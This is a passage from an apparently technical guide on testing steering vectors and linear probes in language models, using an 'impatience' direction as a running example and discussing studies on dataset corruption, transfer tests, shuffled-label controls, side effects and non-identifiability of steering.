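Some pairs in any large dataset will be wrong. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted sets of 800 training pairs for six behaviours, including power-seeking and myopic reward. They tested steering on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering mostly still worked when they corrupted up to 10–20% of the pairs, but beyond that it could change dramatically.

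The damage depended on the type of error. If someone swaps the two sides of a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, those pairs cancel an equal number of correct ones, so on average

$$d_\varepsilon = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,d$$

Swapping 20% of the pairs leaves the vector's direction unchanged but shortens it to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% shortens it to 20%. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in real activations, where swapping shortened the vector far more than it changed its direction. A larger steering multiplier can therefore compensate for most of this, and a probe would still rank replies in nearly the same order. Replacing up to 40% of the pairs with random strings of characters also had little effect on steering.

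Pairs that showed a different behaviour did the most harm, because they turned the vector towards that behaviour. Suppose 20% of the pairs in an impatience dataset contrast anger with calm instead, and the directions for impatience ($a$) and anger ($g$) are perpendicular and equally long. The resulting vector is $0.8a + 0.2g$, whose cosine with $a$ is 0.97. With 40% of such pairs, the cosine is 0.83. Anderson and colleagues warn that the intended behaviour may change so little that nobody notices the added behaviour.

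They also tried replacing the ordinary average with a robust one, devised by Lee and Valiant, that gives less weight to activations far from the centre. This repaired most of the damage, but it was unreliable when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one. When they put power-seeking pairs into a wealth-seeking dataset, the robust method treated correct pairs as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. The behaviours most likely to contaminate an impatience dataset are similar ones such as anger, so the builders can't count on a robust average to remove them, and it is safer to have people read the replies.

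### New scenarios, authors, formats and ways of eliciting

A transfer test applies the direction to examples that differ from the training examples in some known way. The more they differ, the more explanations a success rules out:

| What changes in the test examples | What a success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scenarios | Peculiarities of the training scenarios | The author's habits |
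| The author as well | One author's favourite phrases and plots | Cues that most authors use, such as short replies |
| The format, for example from stories to chat replies | Layout and genre | A provoking user in both formats |
| The elicitation, for example from instructions to scenarios | Obedience and role-play | A neighbouring attitude that both methods evoke |

A test that changes only the scenarios can be weak or fairly demanding, depending on how builders split the data. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a demanding split in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* to study how models assign responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader orders a strike on one of them, knowing that workers are cleaning it. The model rates how much each person is to blame, and probes read five factors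 from its activations, such as whether that person acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm.

Yu and colleagues constructed stories of eight types. They trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar plot. For intention and obligation, accuracy approached 90% in the three largest of the five models, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures also include rewritten Reddit posts, which were split at random between training and testing, so accuracy on new story types alone may be lower.

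Sofroniew and colleagues tested a larger change in material, applying vectors built from stories to ordinary documents and real chats. They report that the passages with the highest readings illustrated the right emotions. They also checked which words each vector makes more likely when it acts directly on the model's output. The "desperate" vector, for example, made "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Looking at the highest readings can show that a vector finds some real cases, but builders need a test set with every example labelled to measure how many it misses.

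In transfer tests, a new format can raise or lower every score by the same amount, so builders should measure AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, instead of applying the old cutoff. They should also have a judge score the test replies for impatience first, because if the new scenarios produce none, a low AUC isn't evidence against the direction.

### Shuffled labels, random projections and text-only baselines

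A probe's accuracy means little if the same procedure is also accurate with meaningless labels. In a shuffled-label test, builders randomly assign "impatient" and "patient" to the training replies, refit the probe, and test it on held-out replies. Its accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets, for instance because both contain replies to the same scenario. In Yu and colleagues' study, accuracy with shuffled labels stayed near 50% in all five models.

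Shuffling the labels can't expose a confound such as reply length, because it breaks the labels' link to reply length as well as to impatience. For example, in *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) built three directions for screening the questions that cancer patients type into a Czech hospital's website. The directions were for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity (how distressing the subject is, regardless of tone). With shuffled labels, performance fell to chance for all three, yet the topic-sensitivity direction mostly tracked subject matter. A question's topic explained 81% of the variation in that direction's scores, compared with 12% and 22% for the two urgency directions.

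Yu and colleagues also compressed each activation to 64 random combinations of its numbers and trained new probes on those. The original probes generally did better. If the new probes had done as well, almost any readout would have recovered the information, and we could have concluded little about a particular direction from a probe's success.

Their text-only baseline was a classifier trained on the words in each scenario, weighted by how distinctive they were. The probes beat it at most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not consistently in the two smallest models, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. In those two models, the probes might largely be detecting word choice.

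This baseline was also at a disadvantage because the classifier received only the scenario, whereas the probes used activations recorded after the model had written out its reasoning, just before it gave its rating. But when Yu and colleagues repeated the measurement at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, average accuracy was slightly higher (73.8% against 71.1%), so the reasoning doesn't explain the probes' success. For impatience, the fairest baseline would use the same reply as the probe and be tested on the same held-out cause of impatience.

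### Changing the attitude or only the wording

A good direction should respond strongly when someone changes the attitude of a reply and weakly when someone rewords it. Starting from "Ctrl+Z, as I've now told you twice", a paraphrase might be "It's Ctrl+Z, which I've told you two times now." A version with the attitude removed might be "Ctrl+Z, which works for most changes too." If $x_i$ is the original, $x_i^{\text{para}}$ the paraphrase and $x_i^{\text{att}}$ the version with the changed attitude, one way to compare them is

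$$R = \frac{\sum_i |d\cdot(h(x_i^{\text{att}}) - h(x_i))|}{\sum_i |d\cdot(h(x_i^{\text{para}}) - h(x_i))|}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the score depends on wording as much as on attitude.

Řeháček and colleagues ran this kind of test on pairs of questions about the same topic. Changing the medical urgency moved the score 3.7 times as far as a paraphrase did, and changing the psychological urgency moved it 6.2 times as far. These scores moved in the expected direction in 94–99% of cases. Changing the topic sensitivity moved the score only 1.9 times as far as a paraphrase did, and in the expected direction in 78% of cases. The test with shuffled labels had not shown this weakness.

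The way the researchers built the dataset caused this. Most urgent questions had a calm counterpart on the same topic, or at least an average of calm questions on that topic. Sensitive questions had no such counterparts, because their topic made them sensitive. For 82% of them, the researchers subtracted the average of all the non-sensitive questions, which were administrative, so the direction mainly separated medical questions from administrative ones.

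These directions come from models that turn a search query into a single list of numbers, not from the activations of an assistant writing a reply. The same test works on an assistant's activations, but the ratios may differ. The test is also less strict if the paraphrases keep the length of the original, because a direction that responds to brevity can then pass. Some of the paraphrases in an impatience test should therefore halve or double the length while keeping the attitude.

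### Neighbouring attitudes

None of these tests can distinguish impatience from anger if the two usually occur together. Campbell and Fiske addressed this kind of problem in 1959 by proposing to check convergent and discriminant validity together, measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

With directions, cosines can take the place of correlations. Suppose builders derive two directions for impatience and two for anger, one from instructions and one from scenarios in each case. Suppose also that the two impatience directions have a cosine of 0.45, the two directions from instructions have a cosine of 0.60, and impatience from instructions and anger from scenarios, which share neither attitude nor method, have a cosine of 0.25. Since 0.45 exceeds 0.25, the two impatience directions share something specific to impatience. But 0.60 exceeds 0.45, so the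 method contributes more to the similarity than the attitude does, and a researcher who had only the directions from instructions would overestimate how similar impatience and anger are.

Cosines are less useful for predicting how steering with a vector will change a model's behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge score the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering had significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. Cosines between the vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

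One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict both results. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs like these in 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant.

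Builders should therefore test neighbouring traits directly. They can score replies that are angry, blunt, brief or unhelpful but not impatient, and compare them with plain and impatient replies. They can also steer with the impatience vector and have the judge score the output for each neighbouring trait. Brevity and detail need particular attention because about 64% of the variation in the side effects Ong and colleagues measured followed a single pattern, from elaborate, proactive answers to terse ones. Many vectors with different names probably make answers terser, and an impatience vector could easily be one of them.

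### Steering as a causal test

Steering experiments need controls, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Yu and colleagues compared each of their vectors with a random vector of the same length and with one computed from shuffled labels. A vector passed only if, compared with both controls and with no steering, it moved the model's judgments in the expected direction on significantly more than half the questions. When they steered at the layer 60% of the way through each model, 33 of 50 combinations of model, task and factor passed. Only nine passed at the final layer, although probes still worked well there, so a property can be easy to read from a layer's activations even when changing it at that layer has little effect.

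Sofroniew and colleagues ran a larger test with the 64 activities, in eight categories, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between. They asked about every pair in both orders, which made 4,032 questions, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing it. Activity of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

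To test whether the vectors influence preferences, the researchers split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector at the words naming the activities in one half, left the other half alone, and repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the standard Elo formula, a steered activity would win about 77% of its contests with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile" against an activity that had been its equal. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's readings had predicted preferences.

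This is strong evidence that the readings are more than a by-product of preferences, but weaker evidence that each vector represents the emotion it is named after. The emotions differ greatly in pleasantness, and the correlation could be just as high if the vectors influenced choices only through pleasantness. A more specific test would compare equally unpleasant emotions on an outcome that only one of them should change. For example, steering towards impatience should produce more reproachful reminders than steering towards boredom or sadness.

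### Why successful steering doesn't settle the meaning

A vector that changes exactly the intended behaviour may still not be the one the model uses. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect, so researchers can't infer from the output which one the model uses.

Their proof rests on three assumptions. The model's computation must be smooth enough for a straight-line approximation to hold for small changes. The prompts must vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations. And activations at the chosen layer must have some effect on the output. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the activation change the output logits. Steering with $v$ at strength $\lambda$ then changes the logits by about $\lambda Jv$. If some vector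 $v_0$ has no effect on them, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any nonzero multiple of $v_0$ therefore gives a different vector with the same effect. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ then steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

The argument is valid wherever such a $v_0$ exists, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. To show that the space of such vectors is large, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. This estimate describes where activations usually lie, but it doesn't establish that changing them in the other dimensions would have no effect, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify this.

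Their experiments covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs, added random perpendicular vectors to it, and had classifiers score the text steered with the original and altered versions. The scores differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally call anything under 0.2 negligible. They also compared each vector with a second one, the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their classifier scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

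These results support a weaker conclusion than the proof does. The added vectors in the classifier tests had length 1, so they would barely alter a much longer steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath matched the lengths and measured the logits directly, the added vectors had large effects. In Qwen, steering moved the logits by 44 to 113 units, depending on the trait. Adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 41 to 118, rather than the roughly zero expected if it had no effect on the output.

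Replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the logits more than adding a perpendicular vector to it did. In Qwen, the addition had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement. Geometry alone predicts a ratio of 0.71 if the model responds equally to both changes per unit of distance, because the addition shifts the steering vector by a distance equal to its own length, while a random replacement is about $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance away.

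The comparison with the second set of vectors has another weakness. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, so if these vectors had strongly affected the traits, about half of them should have shifted the traits the wrong way. None produced a clearly different score, which suggests that steering had little effect on what the classifiers measured.

Quite different vectors can pass the same behavioural test. Anderson and colleagues found that steering still worked after they rotated a vector moderately away from its original direction, and Braun found that seven kinds of prompt produced distinct vectors that steered about equally well. An impatience vector with a cosine of 0.55 to the true direction would probably pass too. Successful steering shows that a vector overlaps with something that affects impatient writing, but not that the rest of the vector is related to impatience.

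Probes provide some of the missing evidence. A component of the direction that has no effect on the model's output would still change the probe's score for any reply whose activations vary along it. If that component is unrelated to impatience, it will make the scores less accurate on new replies. A direction that passes both probing and steering tests therefore has fewer possible interpretations than one that passes either alone.

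### Interpreting mixed results for impatience

Suppose that builders derive a direction from 100 scenarios, comparing impatient and plain replies to the same user. They set its scale so that plain replies average 0 and impatient ones average 1. All the results here are invented:

| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the 100 pairs | Mean cosine 0.45, against 0.10 for unrelated differences | Passes |
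| Scenarios by another model, and by people | AUC 0.93 and 0.86 | Passes |
| Forced-choice questions | AUC 0.56 | Fails |
| Shuffled labels | AUC 0.51 | Passes |
| Words alone, on people's scenarios | AUC 0.71, against 0.86 for the probe | Passes |
| Changed attitude against paraphrase | 4.2 times as far, or 3.5 times when the paraphrase halves the length | Passes |
| Blunt replies without impatience | Average score 0.15 | Passes |
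| Replies that are angry about an insult | Average score 0.85 | Fails |
| Steering, on a 100-point rubric | Impatience +35, anger +33; a random vector raises impatience by 3 | Partly passes |

The direction captures something that a simple classifier can't detect from the words alone, and it isn't an artefact of the fitting procedure, one author's style or reply length. The probe fails on forced-choice questions, so researchers should use it only to interpret written replies, not multiple-choice results. This failure isn't very damaging, since choosing a letter expresses no impatience.

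The result for anger is more serious. Replies that are angry about an insult score almost as high on the probe as impatient ones, and steering raises both attitudes by nearly the same amount. The probe and the steering test could each be misleading for separate reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The direction therefore tracks something broader than impatience.

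These results show at most that, in this model, the direction tracks irritation with the user expressed in written replies, and that adding it makes replies more irritable. They don't show that it detects impatience specifically, or that it is the only direction for irritation, since other vectors might work equally well. To look for a direction more specific to impatience, the builders could compare impatient replies with equally intense angry replies to the same users. If the resulting direction passes the same tests, they can claim to have separated impatience from anger. If it doesn't, either the dataset is still too crude or the model doesn't separate the two attitudes linearly at that layer.
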